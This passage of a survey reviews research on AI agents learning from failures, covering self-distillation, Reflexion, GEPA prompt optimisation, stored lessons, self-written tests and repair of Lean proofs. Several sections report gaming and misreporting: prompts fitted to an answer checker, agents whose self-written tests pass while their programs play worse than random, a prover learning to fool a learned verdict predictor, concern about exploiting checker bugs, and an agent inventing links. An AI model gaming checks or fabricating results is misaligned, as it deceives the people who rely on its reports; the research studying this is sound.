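A further theorem covers the case where the situations change between updates. If the student's and teacher's answers overlap enough, the gap between student and teacher shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of updates.

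*J* is an average over the training tasks, so a model can raise it by memorising their solutions. Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee doesn't resolve the objection about new problems.

The experiments partly address this. For code, Agrawal and colleagues followed SDPO's procedure of training on public tests and scoring on private ones, apparently with the same problems. DistIL solved 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, but these scores are open to the same criticism as SDPO's original results. With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on held-out science questions from the same fields, SDPO 73.0% and GRPO 71.1%.

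The mathematics experiment is the most demanding. The training set was 738 problems chosen so that a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model had failed them in all of 512 attempts, and the teacher saw the correct solutions. The tests were five separate collections of problems, with these average scores:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| GRPO | 55.8% | 66.4% |
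| Copying the solutions | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| SDPO | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| OPSD | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| DistIL | 58.5% | 68.0% |

GRPO left the models unchanged because every attempt failed. Copying the solutions made the models worse, and all three kinds of self-distillation made them slightly better on problems they had never seen. SDPO gained a little here, whereas Kim and colleagues found large losses in mathematics. Part of the difference may be that Agrawal and colleagues reported each model's best checkpoint within the first 100 steps, before much damage could accumulate. Choosing the best checkpoint also favors any method whose scores fluctuate, and GRPO's scores couldn't. DistIL's gains of 1.6 to 2.7 points are small enough for this bias to matter. Only a run with mismatched solutions, like the one Adhinarta and colleagues gave OPSD, could show how much of DistIL's gains comes from the solutions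 themselves.

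## Keeping lessons in notes and prompts

Self-distillation stores a lesson in the model's weights, which most users of commercial models can't change. These users can still have the agent write the lesson down and read it before a later attempt. People can read or delete the note, and a different model can use it. But an agent that misreads its failure may write down a wrong lesson and then follow it.

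### Reflexion

Many systems of this kind adapt a loop that Shinn, Berman and colleagues introduced in *Reflexion* (2023):

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator returns a verdict.
3. A language model reads the attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The agent starts the task again with its last one to three reflections in the context.

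When the evaluator reports only whether an attempt succeeded, the model has to work out what went wrong from the attempt itself. In one ALFWorld household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug first anyway, and succeeded. The advice about the order was probably wrong. Knowing the lamp's location helped, but that knowledge is useless in any other room.

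The agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The comparison agent, which restarted without writing anything, stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Reflection didn't help everywhere. On 100 online shopping tasks, the agent wrote unhelpful notes, and Shinn's team stopped after four attempts. StarChat-beta, a weak model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without reflection.

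### GEPA

Reflexion's notes help with another attempt at the same task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, look for lessons that help on new tasks of the same kind. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and revises its prompt, the standing instructions that it receives with every task:

1. GEPA starts a pool with the original prompt and scores it on a set of validation tasks.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training tasks, recording the model's reasoning, its actions and the evaluator's feedback.
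3. A language model reads this record and proposes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA tries the revision on the same three tasks. If the score improves, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
5. When the allowance of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA sometimes revises a prompt that doesn't have the best average score. Suppose that, of five validation tasks, prompt A passes the first four, prompt B passes only the fifth, and prompt C passes only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks A with probability 4/5 and B with probability 1/5, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Always revising A would lose the lesson in B, which might be the reminder about even-length lists. With Qwen3-8B on four sets of tasks, GEPA's rule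 raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

One of these sets, HotpotQA, has questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. The original prompt for the second search was one line. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, is a page long and includes specific advice. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

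Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, giving GRPO 24,000 attempts on each set:

| Tasks | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
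| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6 percentage points on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO. These counts understate GEPA's savings because they include its validation attempts but only GRPO's training attempts. They also leave out calls to the model that writes GEPA's revisions, which makes GEPA look more efficient.

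The two methods also received different information, with GRPO given only scores and GEPA given written feedback. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was largest, this feedback listed the relevant articles that the system had not yet found. The comparison therefore can't show how much of GEPA's lead came from revising prompts and how much came from better feedback. It also doesn't include a method like SDPO that trains the weights on feedback.

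Prompts have the advantage over weights that they can be reused on a different model. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA code on two newer models. On 250 held-out problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. It improved neither model on HotpotQA, but this doesn't directly contradict the original result, because these models received the relevant paragraphs with each question and didn't have to search for them. The researchers didn't rerun GRPO, so their results support GEPA's gains in mathematics but don't test whether it outperforms training.

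Some of those gains came from learning what the answer checker accepts, which is useful but isn't better mathematics. DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular format, so answers that had narrowly failed the check now passed.

Giummarra and colleagues also calculated how good a useless revision can look. If an optimiser tries *k* revisions and none is truly better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

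σ√(2 ln *k*)/√*n*

where *n* is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in score. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine candidates and 100 tasks, this is 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, and it lost 0.8 on the test. SkillOpt, a related method that edits a file of instructions, raised Qwen's validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points and lowered its test score by 3.2.

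GEPA uses most of its attempts on validation, so validating with fewer attempts would help. The variants in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) use 20 full validations instead of 30, and at least one of them outperforms GEPA on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

### Lessons from failures and successes

GEPA tests each revision before keeping it. Other systems store individual lessons in a memory, often without testing them. *ReasoningBank* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and draws lessons from both successes and failures. For failures, it prompts the model to work out why the attempt failed, write at most three lessons and leave out task-specific details, according to the prompt reproduced in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026). In the version that *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) uses, the agent judges its own attempt without access to hidden rewards.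 If it mistakes a failure for a success, it will store the wrong behaviour as something to repeat.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) measures what the failures add. GPT-5.5 worked through four streams of 200 tasks, each of which required it to find and call several software tools. After every 20 tasks, a model wrote lessons from good and bad steps within the attempts, without seeing the right answers. The agent then used these lessons on the next 20 tasks, so every score came from new tasks:

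| Lessons in the context | Right tools found | Correct tool calls | Mean turns | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from either failures or successes helped. Lessons from failures led the agent to find more of the right tools, and lessons from successes made it more efficient. But adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised final accuracy by only one point, which could easily be chance.

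In one task, a user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, links to resources on diversity, and a sentence using the word "excellent". Without lessons, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary tool, and made up the links. With lessons of both kinds, it searched separately for each part and found tools for all three.

Searching for each part separately is useful throughout such a stream, which may explain why these lessons carried over to new tasks when many of those that Zhao and colleagues studied did not. A developer could also write this advice without watching an agent fail, and the experiment did not test hand-written advice.

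Writing down a lesson doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making the mistake. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks in which the system added lessons after failures. Of its 142 failures, 115 closely resembled at least one later failure. The count doesn't show how many repeats the lessons prevented.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions and then learns that it has failed. Identifying which action was the mistake takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits of information, and the verdict supplies at most one bit. The agent has to get the rest from the record of what it did. This is hard because a mistake may cause no visible trouble until many actions later, and most of the actions may have been sensible. Even for short programs, GPT-4's explanations of what went wrong were often incorrect in an experiment by Olausson and colleagues.

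Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined how wrong guesses do damage later. They collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run of the same task to find where the two first diverged. In 52% of cases, it traced the failure to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson itself was wrong in 20% of cases. In the others, the agent had applied a valid lesson in the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one. These figures describe only harmful lessons, so they don't show how often an agent identifies the right step.

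One of the wrong lessons came from a lamp task like the one in Reflexion. The stored rule was that the task was complete once the object sat beside the lit lamp, although the original attempt contradicted this. To let agents catch such errors, Lee's team linked every lesson to the full record of the attempt behind it. They told the agent to consult the record when a lesson came from a failure, lacked detail or conflicted with another lesson. Average scores over eight sets of tasks were 79.5 without a memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to records.

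The links also reduced the agent's failure rate on normally solved tasks from 6.5% to 4.5%. An agent without memory failed 9.7% of these tasks when the researchers ran it again. Ordinary variation between runs therefore causes many failures that might be blamed on a bad lesson.

Successes can be just as hard to explain. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot learned to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training attempts, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already appeared to be in place. The robot's notes still listed the adjustment as a recommended step, with a caveat that it might not have caused the success. With these notes, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 tests.

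### Archives of scored attempts

An agent can also learn from failures without explaining each one, by keeping an archive of scored attempts and looking for what the good ones have in common. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tested this in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*. Mimetic operators are formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving properties such as conservation. A language model proposed each operator's structure, a conventional solver calculated its coefficients, and a separate verifier accepted or rejected the result.

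| Source of proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Model without an archive | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| Model shown structures only | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |
| Model shown full measurements | 66 of 120 (55.0%) |
| Model shown an "illumination" archive | 64 of 120 (53.3%) |
| Rules based on expert knowledge, without a model | 120 of 240 (50.0%) |

An illumination archive generally keeps good attempts of many different kinds. Both the archive and the full measurements raised the acceptance rate well above random choice, to about the level of the expert rules.

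The experiment also tested whether diagnosing individual failures helps. After a failed proposal, the system decided at random whether to offer the model a chance to refine the program using its diagnosis. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined programs (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh proposals (45%). This is no sign of a benefit, but with so few programs, the data would also fit a true difference of up to about 20 points in either direction.

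The type of failure is a plausible explanation. Of 638 programs for which the solver found no solution and identified the conflicting requirements, 637 broke the same set of equations. These equations link all parts of the operator, so a small correction to one part usually can't fix the failure. An archive lets the model compare entire constructions and move towards the kinds that pass.

The evidence for the archives is weaker than the gap in acceptance rates suggests. De Curtò and de Zarzà don't consider the comparison fully causal because they scheduled the study's three language models separately for each archive condition. The strongest single operator also came from the model given only structures, so an archive with measurements may make acceptable programs more common without producing the best one.

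### Checking a lesson before accepting it

A plausible lesson can be wrong, so the agent still needs to check whether following it helps. In Reflexion's programming experiments, the agent did this with tests it wrote itself. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP. The difference came from the tests, since 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with tests and reflections. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and made harmful edits.

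In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (July 2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues had each agent write a program to play an Atari game and tests to judge the program, then edit both for ten rounds. Seven models and five games produced 35 final programs. All of them scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on its own tests and the lowest possible score in the game. The real evaluation also changed how the game responded to the controls, so the agents' tests could not have covered everything.

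Guo's team then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one. The agent learned only whether the audit accepted the change. If the new program clearly lost the comparison, the system restored the previous program and tests. On Breakout, the audit raised the final score of all six models tested, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0.

Much of this benefit may come from restoring the old version. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep a change, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Unprotected agents often found a good program and later overwrote it. The agent's own tests, though unreliable, prevented most of that loss.

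When the audit's feedback also included numerical scores, five of the six models did worse and the sixth model's performance didn't change. As with hidden tests, agents can fit to a score they see.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any agent can learn from its own evidence. If α is the probability of rejecting a harmless change and β the probability of accepting a harmful one, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

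TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the evidence looks the same for harmless and harmful changes and 1 if it always distinguishes them. At 0.2, the rates of rejecting harmless changes and accepting harmful ones add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. An outside check helps only if it reveals a difference that the agent's own evidence misses, and it can still be wrong. In one run, the hidden audit accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8.

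A correct lesson can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where the procedure from an earlier task no longer worked. After doing the earlier task themselves, the agents succeeded 46% of the time, and only 30% read back the stored result after their first change. The researchers then replaced the agents' own experience with a hand-written record of the earlier task. When the record ended by reading back the result, 84% of the agents did the same and 88% succeeded. When it ended by only announcing that the job was done, 17% read back the result and 58% succeeded. Both records used the outdated procedure, but the habit of checking the result was still useful.

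## Learning from a proof checker

An agent that writes its own notes and tests can be wrong about why it failed. Lean's error messages come from the check that rejected the proof, so they reliably show where the proof failed. If accurate feedback on failure is enough to make repair better than starting again, repair should have the advantage in Lean.

### What Lean returns

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof, usually as a series of *tactics*, commands that each change what is left to prove. Lean runs the tactics in order and keeps a *goal state*, which lists the available facts and the statement still to be proved. If a tactic works, Lean updates the goal state. If not, Lean returns the position of the failure and a message, for example that a name is unknown, that two types don't match, or that goals remain unproved at the end.

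This failed attempt at a competition problem comes from Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_440 (x : ℝ) (h₀ : 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10) : x = 5 := by
  have h₁ : 3 / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
  rw [h₁] at h₀
```

The theorem states that if *x* is a real number and 3/2/3 = *x*/10, then *x* = 5. The `have` line adds a fact, `h₁`, which the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` proves. The last line should use `h₁` to replace 3/2/3 with 1/2 in the assumption `h₀`. Lean rejects this line and reports that it found no instance of the pattern `3 / 2 / 3` to rewrite, although `h₀` starts with exactly that text.

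The message is correct but leaves out the cause. `h₁` doesn't specify a number type, so Lean treats its numbers as natural numbers, whose division rounds down. `h₁` therefore means 0 = 0, which is true but unrelated to the real numbers in `h₀`. Replacing the first 3 with `(3 : ℝ)` fixes the line. An agent can make this fix at once if it knows the rule, but otherwise may well write the same line again. The proof is also incomplete, but the rewrite fails first and hides that problem.

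### What an acceptance guarantees

As the wrong definition of "median" showed, Lean can accept a valid proof of a statement that differs from the intended one. For example, it accepts a proof that 1/2 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. Omitting the label ℝ from a formal problem can therefore turn it into a different problem that still has a valid proof.

The software around Lean can also get the verdict wrong. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and issues a warning instead of an error. In the experiments in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), the checking program at first missed this warning. Of the 3,197 attempts it counted as successes, 224 contained `sorry`. Li and Li corrected those verdicts and rechecked every remaining success.

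A proof checker can also reject valid proofs. Thirty of Li and Li's problems used notation that their version of Lean's library no longer supported, so all 6,360 attempts at them failed regardless of the proof. Time limits can also cause false rejections. Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 proofs that had timed out during training, allowing up to ten minutes each. Lean finished checking 797, and 58% of those were valid.

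### Repairing whole proofs

Li and Li compared repairing a failed proof with starting over in Lean. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. The problems were hard ones from MiniF2F, a set of competition math problems written in formal language. For each problem, they took one failed proof and its error message, then drew four independent attempts from each of several prompts. A problem counted as solved under a prompt if any of that prompt's four attempts passed.

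Every prompt in the table contained the theorem and the instruction "Produce a correct, complete proof." All except the fresh retry also told the model that it had already failed. Li and Li took the wrong errors from other problems and matched them to the right ones by general type and length.

| What else the model saw | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 45 | 34 |
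| The notice of failure only | 33 | 35 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and a wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| The error | 41 | 30 |
| A wrong error | 47 | 32 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

No form of feedback clearly beat fresh retries for either model. When Qwen repaired a failed proof using the proof and its error, it solved five fewer problems than with fresh retries, a difference that could be chance. Of its 668 repair attempts, 106 passed, compared with 110 fresh retries. DeepSeek-Prover's repairs solved about a third as many problems as its fresh retries.

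When Qwen could see its failed proof, it solved 40 problems with the right error message and 27 with a wrong one, so it was using the message's content and not just responding to its presence. Without the failed proof, the right error had no detectable advantage, perhaps because a message about a particular line is hard to use without seeing the line.

The models' own failed proofs hurt performance the most, probably because of anchoring. Qwen copied its failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of another theorem, these rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%, and both models solved about as many problems as with no proof in the prompt. So a long prompt or a bad example can't explain the harm. Adding the correct error message reduced Qwen's exact copying to 11.4% but didn't reduce near-copies, which suggests that the model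 changed the part Lean had flagged and kept the rest.

Error messages helped Qwen mostly by correcting one simple mistake. Fifty of its failed proofs were in Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. Seeing such a proof led Qwen to write more Lean 3, and the error message led it back to Lean 4. On these 50 problems, Qwen solved 8 when shown the failed proof, 25 when shown the proof and the error, and 31 when it retried from scratch. On the other 117, it solved 10, 15 and 14, respectively. So 17 of the 22 additional problems solved with the error message involved Lean 3, which Qwen would often have avoided if it hadn't seen the failed proof.

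Lean flagged an unknown name in 18 of DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs. All 18 names had been valid in 2024 but had since changed. For example, `add_right_neg` is now `add_neg_cancel`. Lean's error messages included the old name but not the new one, and DeepSeek-Prover used the flagged name again in 94% of its repairs on these problems. In the earlier coding example, the error message did contain the function name the model was missing.

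The wording of the prompt mattered as much as feedback. Qwen solved only 15 problems when the prompt gave the theorem but no instruction to produce a complete proof. Researchers using this prompt as a baseline would have seen repair raise the total from 15 to 40 and would probably have credited the error messages, but adding that instruction, a single sentence, raised the total to 45.

### Sixty-four attempts

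Li and Li also let failures accumulate. Each model worked on 11 problems, with ten runs per problem and up to 64 attempts per run. The prompt contained as much of the recent history as would fit. The table gives the share of runs that found a proof, with an equivalent estimate for fresh retries from 640 attempts per problem:

| What the history contained | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| No history (fresh retries) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
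| Errors | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Wrong errors | 57.3% | 81.8% |
| Failed proofs and errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and wrong errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |

The right errors again helped Qwen when it could see its failed proofs, roughly doubling its success, but it again did no better than with fresh retries. With only 11 problems, the 18-point gap between Qwen's repairs and its fresh retries could still be chance. DeepSeek-Prover's 51-point gap is too large to be chance. DeepSeek-Prover's high score with wrong errors is probably noise, because the difference from right errors came from six problems and one of Li and Li's two statistical tests didn't support it.

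After four attempts, Qwen's repairs did about as well as fresh retries (25.5% and 23.8%). The repairs fell behind only later, as in the coding experiments where repair did well early and fresh retries then caught up.

Comparing the methods at equal numbers of attempts also favours repair, because each repair uses far more input tokens. Qwen used about 9,100 for each repair and 115 for each fresh retry. When both methods had 200,000 tokens per run, repair trailed fresh retries by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. Counting only generated tokens, Qwen's repairs matched its fresh retries at a budget of 20,000, but DeepSeek-Prover's still trailed.

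Li and Li advise discarding the failed proof, but their results come from two fairly small models that had raw failures pasted into their prompts. They also cite an agent by Requena and colleagues that used frontier models, library search and a managed context. For that agent, repeated refinement was cheaper and needed fewer samples than repeated single attempts. Library search could have found DeepSeek-Prover's missing names, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

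### Repairing a single step

The case for repair is stronger when the agent fixes one step at a time. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) adds repair to a search that builds proofs tactic by tactic. At each goal state, a small model proposes *K* candidate tactics, and Lean tries them all. The search continues from the most promising of the resulting goal states. Normally it discards any tactic that Lean rejects. With repair, another model receives the rejected tactic, the goal state and Lean's message, and proposes a replacement, up to *R* times.

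The test used 1,990 theorems from LeanDojo, a collection of human-written Lean proofs, with a limit of ten minutes per theorem on one older GPU. The baseline was the same search with *R* = 0:

| Tactics per goal state (*K*) | Proved without repair | Mean time | Proved with one repair | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 29.7 s | 9.0% | 30.3 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 54.9 s | 23.8% | 83.9 s |
| 5 | 29.9% | 116.0 s | 33.5% | 191.6 s |
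| 8 | 34.8% | 200.5 s | 38.7% | 367.3 s |

One repair helped at every *K* and accounted for 84 to 96% of the gain from three repairs. On Lean Workbook, a set of competition problems, with a weaker search and *K* = 5, allowing up to two repairs per tactic raised the share of held-out theorems proved from 19.1% to 31.5%.

But repair takes time that the search could use to try more candidates. The search proved 33.5% of theorems in a mean of 192 seconds with *K* = 5 and one repair, and 34.8% in 200 seconds with *K* = 8 and no repair. Extra sampling was at least as good as repair in this comparison.

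Deng and colleagues argue that mean times are misleading because theorems that hit the time limit inflate them, so they gave each theorem the same limit with and without repair. The search with one repair proved more theorems at almost every limit, and with *K* = 8 its advantage was 2.8 points at ten minutes. The comparison still isn't quite conclusive, because the search without repair often ran out of tactics to try before its time was up. With *K* = 8, it failed on 65.2% of theorems, and if all those failures had lasted the full ten minutes, its mean time would have been at least 391 seconds, but it was 200. It could have used the spare time to try more than eight candidates per goal state, but they didn't test this.

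The repair model, with 4 billion weights, is also much larger than the model that proposes tactics, so some of the gain may come from its greater ability. To measure how much comes from Lean's messages, the researchers would have had to remove or swap them, as Li and Li did.

Even so, repairing a step could work better than repairing a whole proof, for good reasons. Lean has already accepted everything before the failed step, so a repair can't break it. The repair model is given the exact goal at the point of failure and only one short tactic, which leaves little to copy. A bad repair wastes one tactic rather than a complete proof attempt. Repairs are also added to the *K* fresh candidates instead of replacing them, so the search keeps its variety.

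Most successful repairs were small. With *K* = 8, one repair turned 6.2% of 89,634 rejected tactics into valid steps. The rate was 14.6% for tactics that had made no progress and 1.8% for type mismatches, which often call for a different approach.

### Training a model to repair proofs

Deng and colleagues' repair model comes from *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026). Public collections of Lean proofs contain almost no failures, so Wang's team made failed proofs by damaging 39,492 correct ones. They replaced a theorem the proof used with a similar one, swapped tactics, or had a language model rewrite either one line or the whole end of the proof. They kept the versions that Lean rejected. Their dataset, APRIL, has 260,125 failed proofs, each with Lean's error, the goal state, the correct proof and an explanation by a language model.

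Training on APRIL made models better at repairing failed proofs. On 1,835 failed proofs of theorems kept out of training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights went from repairing 1.1% to 27.4% in a single try. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a specialised prover, went from 15.5% to 34.6%. The 32-billion-weight version of that prover repaired 26.8% without training on APRIL.

Learning to explain the errors made the models slightly worse at fixing them. When Wang and colleagues left the explanations out of training, Qwen's repair rate rose to 31.2% and Goedel's to 36.7%. In the training format, the explanation comes before the corrected proof, so a wrong diagnosis may lead to a wrong repair. But the trained Qwen's explanations helped another model, DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the proofs with them and 4% with the untrained Qwen's.

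These experiments measure how often a model can fix a failed proof, but not how often it could prove the same theorem from scratch. The damaged proofs are also unusually easy to repair in one respect, since each started as a correct proof and a small edit can restore it. A model's own failed proofs may not be fixable with a small edit. Wang's team collected such failures from one prover and gave them to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, but that model typically wrote a new proof instead of using the old one.

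### What current provers use

Most of the leading provers of 2025 and 2026 use Lean in more than one way. *Compile to Compress* (2026) distinguishes training on synthetic proofs, reinforcement learning, self-correction from compiler messages, and large pipelines or agents. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines very large-scale reinforcement learning with search. Goedel-Prover-V2 adds self-correction to training on generated proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent direct access to Lean and a theorem search tool.

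Many of them also divide a theorem into smaller statements. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Hilbert both do this recursively, and Hilbert proves the pieces using informal reasoning and retrieved facts. Checking the pieces separately shortens the search. If a proof needs five lemmas and the model proves each on 20% of attempts, a complete proof passes about once in 3,125 attempts. With separate checks, the model needs about 25 short attempts in total, even if it never reads an error message. The difficulty is choosing lemmas that are true and together prove the theorem.

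It is hard to tell how much each ingredient contributes. Deng and colleagues reviewed AlphaProof, Seed-Prover, Aristotle and other recent systems and found no experiment that isolated whether repair uses a fixed budget better than more sampling. Wang and colleagues cite a claim by Seed-Prover's developers that refinement with compiler messages is 32 to 128 times more efficient than independent attempts. This differs greatly from Li and Li's result, but Seed-Prover is a much larger system that also uses lemmas and long reasoning, so the messages may account for only part of the gain.

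The effect of verdicts is clearer. Milikic and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO, using only Lean's verdicts as rewards. On MiniF2F, pass@1 rose from 53.8% to 62.4%, while pass@32 fell from 72.8% to 71.3%. This fits earlier evidence that training on verdicts mainly makes a model better at what it can already do.

Newer designs try to use Lean's messages without keeping a long history of old attempts. *Compile to Compress* treats compiler output as a compressed description of a failure that keeps the defect and drops incidental differences between proofs. It trains a model on corrections, partly by expert iteration, so that the model can fix errors locally without that history. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) uses Lean's output to decide whether to keep, refine or restart an attempt. It does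 not train its models on that output and leaves such training to future work.

### Predicting Lean's response

Checking proofs can take a large share of training time. For Milikic and colleagues, checking 1,024 proofs with 64 copies of Lean took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step, and the GPUs sat idle meanwhile. They therefore trained language models on 4.84 million programs to predict Lean's response. One model estimates whether a proof is valid. If it predicts that the proof is valid, a second model goes through the proof, writes out the goal states and errors Lean would probably return, and rejects the proof if these include an error.

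Together the two models gave the right verdict on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs and ran about four times as fast as Lean. But the predicted feedback was less reliable on invalid proofs, where an agent would need it for repair. In a balanced sample, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for how well it matched Lean's feedback on valid proofs, but only 0.62 on invalid ones. The feedback model also missed the error entirely in 260 of 1,002 invalid proofs.

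The predictors worked well as a source of verdicts for training. Milikic's team ran them at the same time as Lean and stopped Lean when they finished, after about 90 seconds. The team used Lean's verdict for the 43% or so of proofs that had one, and the prediction for the rest. Training steps took 31% less time, and the final prover, with a pass@1 of 62.2%, did about as well as one trained on Lean alone. Simply giving Lean less time per proof saved as much time but lowered pass@1 to 59.8%.

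The prover could learn to write invalid proofs that the predictor accepts. The two-model predictor accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at the end of the 250 recorded training steps. The researchers' weakest predictor, a small classifier, accepted 99.6% by the end. Lean's exact verdicts on the final tests show that the two-model predictor's errors did little harm in this run, but a longer run might give the prover more time to exploit them.

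### A verdict on 17 million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how much a proof checker's verdict can establish without an explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 100 a day would take almost seven years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors within hours of the release and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the entire exported proof in 28 minutes.

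The formal statement also wasn't written to suit this proof, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The checker itself could still have had a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs and that some people worried agents would exploit them instead of proving theorems. He had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he had built a checker, con-leche, whose own correctness is formally verified, and it accepted the proof.

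Torres describes two cases that show the value and the limits of such a verdict. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, that aimed to prove a more general hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours other readers using AI models reported problems. In the second case, researchers found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof, so Lean's acceptance applied only to the Lean version.

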